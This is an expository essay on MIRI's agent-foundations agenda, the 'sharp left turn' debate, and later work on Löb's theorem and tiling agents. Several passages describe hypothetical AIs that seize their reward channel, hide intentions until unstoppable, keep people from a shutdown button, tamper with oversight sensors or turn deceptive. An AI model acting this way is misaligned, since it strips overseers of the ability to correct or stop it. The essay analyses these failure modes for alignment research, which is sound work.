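# Whether later alignment-theory programmes solve the problems MIRI found hard, or easier ones

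## What problems did MIRI set out to solve, and how did that work end?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, even when the systems become more capable than the developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, was among the first groups to treat this as a technical problem. From 2013 its main work was agent foundations, mathematical research on what an agent is and how it could reason, choose and pursue goals reliably. MIRI later gave up this research because it judged the work too slow. Researchers elsewhere, including some who once worked with MIRI, have continued it and report progress on four of its problems. How much that progress should change anyone's view of alignment depends on whether they have solved the problems MIRI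 posed or easier ones under the same names.

The institute did not start with alignment. Its founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what it then called Friendly AI. For some years much of its effort still went into conferences, public outreach and building a community around such questions. That changed in April 2013, when MIRI (2013) announced a shift to "Friendly AI math research". The announcement divided the open problems into those that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, and those that a mathematician could start on at once. MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems would turn into mathematical ones in time, but it began with the mathematics, partly for practical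 reasons. Good philosophical work was hard to buy, whereas mathematicians would look at a well-posed problem whether or not they cared about AI. (Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on one draft within hours of its appearing online.)

### Why theory came before building

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued for doing theory first because they worried that tests reveal too little about a system cleverer than its testers. As an example, they cited Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who in 2002 used a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds designs by variation and selection, to find a circuit that oscillates. The search settled on a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant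 would never have produced this result. Similar surprises from a smarter-than-human system could be catastrophic, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted, in addition to any testing, a formal account of what problem the system has to solve and why it should be expected to succeed. They thought that work on specifying the problem could begin at once, but that explaining why a system should succeed would have to wait for real systems.

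MIRI's researchers took chess as a model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a chess move does not necessarily follow from the one before, as a step in a calculation does. Claude Shannon supplied the missing idea in a 1950 paper, where he described play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, and it took another forty-six years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat a world champion. But without the idea of the tree, it would have been very hard to explain why any practical shortcut should be trusted.

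MIRI (2015) turned this into a rule for choosing problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the task were much simpler. If a programmer with unlimited computing power and an easy goal still cannot write the program, the obstacle is a missing idea rather than slow hardware. From the problems that passed this test, MIRI kept those that mathematicians could work on immediately, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve along the way, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI.

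The rule relies on a particular picture of an ideal reasoner. An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in observations and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. A utility function represents the goal by giving every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome *o* is if the agent takes that action:

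EU(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

An ideally rational agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is such an agent for environments that are unknown beforehand. It treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis and gives simpler programs more weight. It discards those its observations contradict and picks the actions that lead to the most reward according to the rest. No computer, however large, can run AIXI exactly, but it describes what a perfect solution to a reward-seeking problem would look like.

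AIXI also showed the limits of existing theory. The agent sits outside its environment, with one channel for observations and one for actions, whereas a real AI is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Its reward arrives through the observation channel. Soares and Fallenstein argued that an agent very good at maximising such a reward would probably seize control of the channel and neglect the work the reward represented. Punishing it for trying would only give it a reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

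Their agenda therefore posed three challenges. Developers would have to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, specify goals that are in fact beneficial, and make sure the agent cooperates when they correct it, since early designs will inevitably contain mistakes. Most of the questions mathematicians could already tackle concerned reliable pursuit. They included how to reason about mathematical claims one has not yet proved and what makes a decision good.

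### The four problems

MIRI wanted reflective stability, which means that an agent examining its own goals and reasoning would not choose to change them. An AI that builds a smarter successor, or rewrites itself into one, needs to know beforehand whether the successor will still work for the same goal. It cannot check every move in advance, because an AI that could foresee all its successor's moves would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the AI does, the AI's reasoning is sound, and so the successor's is sound too, but agents that rely on formal proof cannot in general accept this argument without becoming inconsistent. MIRI called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

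A stable agent will hold on to bad goals as firmly as good ones, so MIRI wanted agents to be corrigible, meaning that they would let developers correct, alter or shut them down, and would preserve developers' ability to do so. The shutdown problem is the narrower task of designing a competent agent that shuts down when asked and does not try to influence whether anyone asks. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, Soares described a system that must fill a cauldron and has a suspend button. The system is more likely to fill the cauldron if nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If its designers reward it for stopping, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that penalties for deception would help, since a clever agent would look for conduct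 that the definition of deception didn't cover. They wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive.

Ontology identification is the problem of getting an AI to locate the things its goal refers to in its own model of the world, and to find them again whenever the model changes. MIRI asked how one would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's method does not help, because the agent runs each hypothesis as a program and sees which observations come out, but does not examine the program's internals to count carbon atoms. Even if the programmers solved this and the AI found the atoms in its model, it might then learn better physics, and its new model would contain protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing labelled "carbon atom".

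The last problem, value specification, was to state an AI's aim in a way that stays good when a very competent system pursues it. An AI told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnap people as test subjects. Its operators meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but that qualification rests on shared human knowledge that nobody can write out in full. Soares and Fallenstein thought that an AI would have to learn values from examples, but they warned that it could learn the wrong ones. The simplest lesson from many scenes of happy people labelled "good" may be that humans value human-shaped machines that imitate happiness. An AI that works out what people meant may still not act on it, just as humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

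### How the work ended

MIRI's *2018 update* described the purpose of this research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. MIRI did not expect solutions to these problems to amount to a design for a safe AI, but it counted a fair number of successes at deconfusion. They included early statements of corrigibility and the Löbian obstacle, new theories of decision-making, and logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Soares also reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is about agents that approve successors like themselves. He left the details for a later paper, which he did not consider urgent.

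MIRI had also begun a second, engineering-heavy line of research in 2017, while continuing its work on agent foundations. Staff built software to test their intuitions, hoping to find new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train neural networks. MIRI kept the technical details private.

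In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares said that this second programme had "largely failed". He was not referring to agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI picked out two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which models reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. Soares was unsure whether the second programme's failure was due to MIRI's own execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory. Part of the reason for losing hope, he wrote, was that the work was moving too slowly given how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might arrive.

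After a period of looking for better plans, MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thought it very unlikely that the alignment field could make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That judgement depended partly on how much time remained. Some staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, more impressive than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. MIRI also complained that most alignment research either missed the core difficulties or assumed them away. That complaint presupposes some test of when a reformulated problem is still the same problem.

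The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as a separate group, but decided against both. According to MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI praised the team's research in the same newsletter.

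In its announcements, MIRI said that its research was too slow for the time available, not that alignment was impossible. A shorter forecast can make a worthwhile research programme hopeless even if nobody has learned anything new about the mathematics. In 2018 MIRI still called its goal "difficult, but possible", and it listed among its own contributions the understanding that an aligned AI could exist at least in theory. By the 2024 announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further. They held that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first enhance human minds, perhaps by uploading them to computers, so that smarter people could work on the problem. Their view concerns the problem's difficulty as well as the time available, but it still assumes that someone could succeed. The inference at issue, that the alignment problem is intrinsically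 hard since MIRI tried to solve it and failed, goes beyond what MIRI said about its pace.

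## When does a reformulated problem still count as the same problem?

Judging MIRI's complaint that most researchers miss the core difficulties or assume them away requires knowing how a new problem can differ from an old one. The travelling salesman problem illustrates the possibilities. The task is to find the shortest route that visits each city on a list exactly once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also provide fast methods for a very large class of other problems. Most computer scientists suspect that no such method exists.

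### Five relations between problems

A factory that drills hundreds of holes in a circuit board and wants to move the drill as little as possible faces the travelling salesman problem, with holes in place of cities. Anyone who can solve one problem can solve the other by relabelling the points. They are the same problem, despite the different vocabulary, because the translation works in both directions.

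A *weakened* problem drops or relaxes one of the original requirements. For example, a delivery company might settle for a fairly short route instead of the shortest. In 1976 Nicos Christofides published a fast method whose routes are at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. The company gets an answer in reasonable time, but gives up the requirement that the route be the shortest possible.

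A *restricted* problem keeps the requirements but assumes conditions under which the difficulty does not arise. If all the cities lie on a circle and the van travels in straight lines, the shortest route visits them in order around the circle. That solution is exact, but it doesn't help a company whose cities don't lie on a circle.

Sometimes the difficulty comes from the formalism. Suppose a delivery van must serve several towns, one of which lies at the end of a dead-end road. Requiring a route that visits every town exactly once makes the deliveries look impossible, because the van has to come back through the neighbouring town. But the customers don't mind how often the van passes through, so the requirement can be dropped. The impossibility is then a *dissolved* problem, although finding the shortest route is as hard as before.

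Finally, the company could send its parcels by post. This is a *bypass*, since the company no longer needs a route. It may have eliminated the problem or only passed it to the post office.

Real results often combine several of these relations. In *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*, Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026) studied a method whose general guarantee, a factor of 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶, was only just better than Christofides's. They proved a factor of 10/7, about 1.43, for one special class of maps. Their problem is weakened, because the routes need not be the shortest, and restricted, because the proof covers only that class. But the class includes maps on which the method does no better than 11/8, so their improvement did not come from leaving out everything difficult. The 10/7 guarantee does not carry over to other maps, but their analysis might. Jin and colleagues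 hope it will, since nobody has reason to think the general guarantee is the best possible.

### Questions for a claimed solution

The same considerations give five questions to ask about any result that claims progress on one of MIRI's problems.

1. Which of the original requirements remain? MIRI wanted a corrigible agent to preserve its developers' ability to correct it, so an agent that merely stops when told to meets only part of the requirement.
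2. What does the result assume? An assumption does no harm if it holds for the systems people actually build, just as the rule for circles is all that a company needs if its cities do lie on a circle.
3. Does the original obstacle still appear in the new model? If it does not, the obstacle may have been an artefact of the old formalism, or the new formalism may have no means of expressing it. To tell which, one has to ask whether a real system would run into it.
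4. Would a solution carry back to the original problem, either as it stands or by supplying a method that others could extend?
5. Would solving the new problem be enough for safety?

A weakened guarantee can be quite strong and still fail the last of these. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses methods of supervising AI that come with a proof that the AI is honest in all but a small fraction ε of cases. That would be excellent for most products, but in medicine, or where an AI does research on AI and could copy itself out of its developers' control, a single error might cause great harm. AISI therefore asks whether anyone can limit what a system can do in the remaining cases.

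The AISI agenda openly reformulates alignment problems, with the stated aim of putting them "in more tractable terms". It treats failures of alignment as failures of learning, for instance when a model does well on its training data and then acts unsafely in a different setting. Scientists often reformulate problems, and this is fine as long as they go on to ask what their answer implies for the original problem.

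MIRI also reformulated the problem, by giving the programmer in its thought experiments unlimited computing power, which no real system will ever have. This is a good way to find missing ideas, but a solution found this way may not work on a real computer. AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for today's largest models. It contrasts these guarantees with results about "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors", which are ideal predictors that, like AIXI, weigh every possible computer program.

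Formal proof was another of MIRI's simplifications. It makes the idea of trusting a successor precise, but people rarely trust one another because of a proof, so some of the difficulty might come from the formalism. MIRI's leaders also didn't think that safety required certainty. In a footnote to *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called it "silly" to seek provable safety guarantees for AGI, and he was willing to call an AGI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A later result could therefore give up formal proof and still be close to what MIRI needed. Later results have to be compared with the purpose of each requirement as well as its wording.

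### The sharp left turn

In the same essay and a sequel, both from 2022, Soares made the best-known charge that alignment researchers have substituted easier problems for the hard ones. He argued that AI systems will at some point take a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities begin to work far beyond the situations their training covered, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but their alignment does not extend equally far.

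Soares's main analogy comes from human evolution. Hunger and sexual desire led apes to pass on their genes well enough, but when humans became able to reason about genes, they kept eating because they liked food rather than in order to reproduce.

He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more generally capable. What it learned about avoiding mistaken beliefs still works in the new situations, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down, and it may start to deceive them.

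Soares gave two reasons to expect this. First, a system learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so training in almost any environment makes it more generally competent, but nothing pushes its goals towards its developers' goals with the same force. Second, a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, which works against any training to accept shutdown.

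Evolution is only one case, and it may be a poor comparison. One commenter objected that natural selection never acted on human goals directly. It shaped the brain's learning process and reward system, and people then learned their values during their lives. On this view, how a person's values develop is more relevant evidence. Soares accepted that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the difficulty and adjust their training. He also admitted that his theory was inconvenient, because he expected little further warning before the sharp left turn. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without such a turn, but he could not say beforehand which levels.

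Others hold the opposite view, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, attributes part of this disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI will have and how closely people will supervise it.

### Which plans address it?

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares asked whether each of more than a dozen plans would help with the sharp left turn. Many seemed to him to solve what would count here as a restricted problem. In his view, research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to train a system to report what an AI knows, assumed that the AI gains most of its abilities gradually through gradient descent. If it gained them another way, as humans gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes, its concepts might change faster than the reporting system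 could follow.

Other plans tried to bypass the alignment problem. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested dividing AI into narrow services, none of which would pursue long-term goals of its own. Soares expected that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain a general intelligence, and aligning that service would pose the entire original problem.

He responded differently to a proposal to train AI to be truthful. Nobody knows how to make a very capable system pursue a concept we choose, even one as simple as diamond, and truth is much harder to specify. The proposal therefore still required solving the old problem, and for a harder concept.

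Soares counted nine or more approaches that assumed the key problems away or hoped to avoid them, and about two others that might add a little safety if someone else solved the main problem. He thought only about four attacked part of the problem itself. MIRI supported three of these because, Soares said, it offered funding to almost everyone whose work met his standard. The fourth was John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts because those concepts reflect real patterns in the world. Soares did not expect this research to succeed, but he counted it as an attempt on the right problem. He also thought the three MIRI-supported lines of work might take a century at their current rate of progress.

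The charge that later programmes substitute an easier problem does not depend on the original problem being exceptionally hard. Soares said it was "flatly false" that he considered alignment exceptionally hard, and compared it to other scientific fields that humanity has mastered. He was pessimistic in 2022 because hardly anyone was working on the central part.

Soares had written most of the critique as imaginary conversations with the researchers, and he admitted that he had not checked most of these with them. Some said he had got them wrong. Wentworth denied spending much time on describing human values, which his imaginary counterpart had claimed to do. Stuart Armstrong, whose research concerns how to extend a concept to new situations, said that asking humans to label ambiguous examples was only a minor part of his work. A researcher on the latent-knowledge project said that Soares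 had misdescribed its aim and that it was never intended to deal with a sharp left turn.

One researcher on the truthfulness proposal replied that it was not an attempt at the hard part of alignment either. He accepted that Soares could criticise him for choosing other work, but not for missing the point. He still found the hard part too unclear and thought a direct attack would probably miss it, so he preferred to work on related questions and return to it from time to time. These replies correct Soares's account of what the researchers were trying to do, but do little to change his count, since most of those who replied agree that their work was not aimed at the problem he had in mind.

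Rohin Shah, another of the researchers Soares discussed, accepted that the plans he favoured did not engage much with a sharp left turn, but said this was because he did not expect one. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. If there is no sharp left turn, a method that works only without one may be enough. Whether Soares's charge is fair therefore depends partly on whether a sharp left turn will happen, which comparing problem statements cannot settle.

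### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth tried to explain why a whole field might drift towards easier problems. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

He suggested that selection is one cause. A new researcher, Alice, works on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob chooses AI debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He soon has some small results to show, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. The field can fill up with people like Bob in this way without either of them being dishonest.

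The other cause is a reflex. Carol notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so she cannot rely on accurate feedback. She sees no way to start without such feedback and turns back to something easier. Afterwards she may add an assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it, or say that an easier version will at least be useful. In the terms used here, she restricts or weakens the problem before she has a reason to.

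Wentworth presented this as an explanation of why the field works on the wrong problems. He took for granted that it does, and referred readers to Soares's critique and his own earlier posts for evidence. He also noted that selection would favour easy work even if it were the right work. His account is a good reason to check whether a result has changed the problem, but it cannot show that any particular result has done so. A later reviewer argued that much of what he called streetlighting is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. Another found the account of Carol's reflex insightful, but thought people can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at "the problem".

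The machine-learning researcher Leo Gao accused Wentworth of a "nirvana fallacy", rejecting real progress because it falls short of an ideal. Gao drew a comparison with language processing, where many specialists used to say that neural networks learned only the surface of language and had made no progress on real understanding. They were right about many of the networks' weaknesses, but the networks turned out to be a large step forward, and more direct approaches to intelligence did no better. Gao agreed that most research in any field is useless, but concluded that work on a hard problem does not always look like work on its hardest part.

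Wentworth replied that he was troubled by the quality of the most successful work, since every field produces plenty of bad work. His proposed test was whether a piece of research would still be relevant after someone had solved the rest of the problem, given that the solution would probably change several other things in unpredictable ways. Gao answered that important work in AI had often been unpopular too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early large language model, and an important paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out. The two agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might pass Wentworth's test, although he thought it would need about ten times as long as was likely to be available.

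Gao's analogy shows that an indirect route can work. But many indirect routes in language processing failed, and people could tell which ones worked only by testing the resulting systems. Wentworth's test is close to asking whether a solution to the reformulated problem would carry over to the original, and it has the advantage that one can try to apply it beforehand.

### Who has identified the hard part?

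In some of these disputes, the two sides disagree about what the problem is. In 2021 the researcher Adam Shimi complained that MIRI's leaders had never given a good argument against aligning AI with methods based on current machine learning. He compared them to founders of cancer research who decide that no experiment on cells could ever help and that only a very abstract mathematical theory will do. Another researcher rejected this comparison and offered his own, in which Yudkowsky is worried about ageing and people who say they agree with him keep proposing radiotherapy for cancer. Shimi answered that scientists who study ageing use ordinary laboratory methods too, and that some of the researchers in question were working on the core problems. The second comparison at least distinguishes how hard the problem is from how much the available methods can do, which Shimi's had conflated.

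Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, took up the first of these in his reply to Soares. He recommended working on the hardest difficulties that one can describe concretely, while accepting that others will turn up later. His team would write down a particular way in which an AI might come to handle situations far from its training, such as reasoning from a causal model that holds everywhere or continuing to learn by trial and error after its release. They would then ask whether a proposed alignment method would still work, and add any gap they found to their list of problems. Christiano thought Soares's talk of a sharp left turn was too vague for this purpose. He argued that existing alignment methods failed for much more basic reasons, and that nobody had an example of one that overcame all the concrete objections and failed only because of a sharp left turn.

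Wentworth objected that Christiano's method assumed that finding a faithful, concrete version of the problem was not the hard part, and would automatically fail if it was. Wentworth preferred to look for a difficulty that seemed to recur across many plans, then find a formulation that captured all of those cases. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant only a specific account of how a particular method would fail, not a formal one. He pointed out that cryptographers make progress by stopping known kinds of attack, and that it would not help them much to hear that the real difficulty was security in general. Another participant worried that Wentworth's approach could lead people to spend any amount of time formulating a part of the problem that did not exist. Wentworth thought they would have plenty of opportunities to notice this while trying to formalise it.

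Christiano's demand seems reasonable when someone wants to use the sharp left turn to dismiss other people's results, because checking whether an obstacle still appears in a new model requires a description good enough to recognise it. But Wentworth is right that a problem can be real before anyone can describe it, so the lack of a good description does not show that the plans are safe. MIRI's four problems are easier to check than the sharp left turn because MIRI wrote down what it wanted from a solution. The Löbian obstacle is the most exact of the four, since it follows from a theorem.

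## Can an AI system yet be shown to trust the successors it builds?

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is such a system, because one can encode every proof as a number. Let T be a system of this kind, and let □φ stand for the statement that T has a proof of φ. It seems natural that T should prove □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true") for every φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, states the theorem that rules this out:

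If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement.

The derivation needs three facts. First, whenever T proves X, it also proves □X. Second, T proves that if X → Y and X both have proofs, then so does Y. Third, T proves that if X has a proof, then so does □X. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

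1. A standard method of self-reference yields a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. Roughly, L means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ".
2. If L has a proof, then □L → φ has one too, and so does □L. Together they give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it proves □L → φ.
4. L is equivalent to □L → φ, so T proves L.
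5. T therefore also proves □L, and by step 3 it proves φ.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for AI in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", agents that approve successors like themselves. Their agent performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. An action counts as safe if it leads either to nothing important or to the agent's goal. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent can show from the successor's design that the successor will perform an action *b* only if □Safe(*b*). To conclude that *b* is safe, the agent also needs □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*).

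Since the agent cannot foresee which action a cleverer successor will pick, it needs this implication for every *b*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used the term "Vingean principle" for the requirement that trust should not depend on such foresight. But if T proves the implication for every *b*, then by Löb's theorem it also proves Safe(*b*) for every *b*, including the most destructive actions available. An agent whose proof system is sound therefore cannot approve even an exact copy of itself in this way, although people outside the system may have good reason to believe that T's proofs are correct.

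### Early ways round the obstacle

One workaround is to give the successor a weaker proof system. An agent that uses T plus axioms stating that T's proofs are correct can trust a successor that uses T alone. That successor can trust only a still weaker system, so the chain of trusted successors eventually ends. Starting with an infinite stack of extra axioms does not help, because any descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that measure the height of such stacks) ends after finitely many steps.

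With this kind of self-improvement, each generation of the AI would also be worse at mathematics than the last. For example, in the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true makes the general proof possible.

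In their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two constructions in which the trust does not run out. In one, the first agent's system T₀ trusts T₁, which trusts T₂, and so on. The plain version is inconsistent, because T₀ can prove that its own proofs would also work one step up, and so it ends up trusting itself. In the repaired version, each Tₙ trusts the next system only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. T can prove this for any given *n* but not for all *n* together, which blocks the argument that made the plain version inconsistent. The drawback is that T₀ can prove that the condition fails for some *n*, so the agent is convinced that set theory is inconsistent.

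The other construction, by Benja Fallenstein, uses an unknown number *k* to limit how far ahead the agent's trust extends. When a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, the agent concludes that it is safe for *k* − 1. The designers know that *k* can be as large as they like, but the agent does not, and it is unclear what *k* would mean to the agent.

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces provability with a looser notion, assertibility. This lets a system in effect verify its own soundness, but Weaver had to give up the rule that every statement either is or is not assertible.

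These constructions show that Löb's theorem does not rule out all self-approving agents. They keep MIRI's formal requirement, but the resulting agents hold beliefs or follow rules that nobody would choose for a real AI.

Modelling reasoning as belief rather than formal proof is not enough to remove the obstacle. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy satisfy the same three conditions as T, and they become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem, but any consistent logic has to give something up.

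### Promising a proof later

A more recent result keeps ordinary proof but changes what the agent has to prove. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that must either respond to an offer of chocolate or read another program's source code and decide whether to accept that program as its successor. The designers want it to accept many successors, provided that every program in the chain still takes the chocolate, which stands in for safe behaviour.

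Suppose we call a program good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of successors it could start. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y whenever T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, this program is good. But before the program can accept a copy of itself, T has to prove that the program is good. This runs into the Löbian obstacle again, because T would have to prove □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y, including those that refuse the chocolate.

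Payor then redefined a "good" program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good in the same sense. A program that accepts exactly the successors T proves good can now accept itself. T only has to show that if a successor is provably good, then it is provably good, which is trivial.

A similar change fails. Suppose an agent may act if the action is safe *or* if T proves that the agent may act. A proof of permission is then enough for permission, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the agent may take any action. Payor's definition avoids this because it requires the chocolate *and* a proof about the next program, so a proof can never replace good behaviour.

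This is a weaker version of the problem. The program never concludes that its distant successors will take the chocolate, only that each one it accepts will come with a proof. Inferring the behaviour from the proofs requires assuming that what T proves is true, which the program still cannot do. This matters little to designers who already trust T, since they can draw the conclusion themselves. The result's limited scope matters more. Payor called the tweak "brittle" and noted that someone had proposed the idea thirteen years earlier. The program also rejects some successors it should accept, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists. And taking the chocolate is a single answer that can be read from the code, whereas a real AI's safety depends on what its actions do to the world.

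One reader objected that many predicates might fit a definition that refers to itself, so programs built with different ones would not trust one another. The reader later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all these predicates are equivalent.

Payor suspected that the underlying trouble arises because a proof of fixed length has to show that proofs of every length can be trusted. This is a reason to ask how Löb's theorem behaves when proofs have a limited size, which Levine lists as an open problem. If T has a proof of □P → P that is *k* symbols long, how long might the shortest proof of P have to be? An upper bound that is polynomial in *k* and the length of P, with explicit constants, would give a length within which P must have a proof.

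Levine raises the problem because of a case where Löb's theorem is useful. FairBot is a program that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If they search only proofs up to some maximum length, they still cooperate once the maximum is large enough, but how large it must be is unknown.

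*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) has since strengthened this argument. Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem had assumed that T can check a proof using another proof whose length grows only in proportion to the length of the first. The paper replaced this assumption with a theorem that allows polynomial growth, and showed that this is enough. It establishes that a threshold exists but not its size, which Levine wants to know. Knowing the size could also help with tiling, by showing how long a successor's proofs may be before trusting them becomes dangerous.

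### From proof to probability

The argument for requiring proof is that small risks add up. An AI that rewrites itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goal each time, will almost certainly corrupt it. One reader of Payor's post suggested making the risk shrink with each generation, so that the total stays small however many generations there are. Payor answered that this only helps if there is a reason to believe the probabilities, and asked why anyone should expect them to be reasonable for safety in particular.

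Probabilistic reasoning has a clear advantage because Löb's theorem does not hold for it, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013, although he did not prove that any agent tiles. In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system of probabilities can describe its own values without contradiction, as long as the description is only approximate. The approximation can be as close as one likes, but a computer could not feasibly run the system. Later work at MIRI used "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that report the output of any computation, including the one consulting them. An agent with such a device can easily trust its successor because it can look up what the successor will do, but this violates the Vingean principle.

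A further suggestion comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which studies rules for estimating quantities from incomplete arguments. Such an estimator might change its estimate when given evidence that a good argument for some conclusion exists, even without the argument itself. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, but according to the paper, investigating it properly would require a much clearer picture of how the estimator works.

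Logical induction, which MIRI counted among its successes in 2018, is more developed. It treats each mathematical statement as a stock that pays out if the statement turns out to be true. The stock's price each day serves as the statement's probability, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The prices must keep any trader with limited computing time and limited losses from making unlimited profits. Over time, the system's current probabilities also come to agree with its forecasts of its future probabilities.

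Sam Eisenstat used this method to prove a limited tiling result. His agent chooses one of two actions on every turn and may consider handing the next few turns to some other procedure. Under certain assumptions, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing by doing so. The researcher who wrote up the proof explained at length why this is not yet what one wants:

- The other procedure has to be a fixed sequence of actions that the agent can easily compute for itself. The agent can work out what it is comparing itself with, which avoids most of the difficulty of trusting something cleverer.
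- The agent must value "whatever I choose" as highly as the particular action it goes on to choose, even after a stretch of unfamiliar behaviour. But agents learn little about actions they never take, and rewriting their own code is usually one of these.
- The result covers only a fixed number of steps. A swimmer may be sure that steady swimming would reach a distant island, and still stay on the beach because of small doubts about whether he would keep going at each stage.
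- The environment responds only to the agent's actions, so the result leaves out situations in which somebody predicts the agent.

Trust in a future self appears in this restricted problem, but only where the alternatives are simple and the agent already judges its own choices well.

### Trust as having no wish to change

Abram Demski, who had worked on these questions at MIRI, gave up on the proof-based approach. He thought results about probability and expected utility could be strong enough and needed fewer suspicious tricks. In late 2024 he knew of nobody else from the earlier research on tiling who was still working on it.

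In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if the earlier stages of an agent with those properties trust its later stages. The definition of trust also covers people who trust an AI, and an AI that leaves people free to shut it down.

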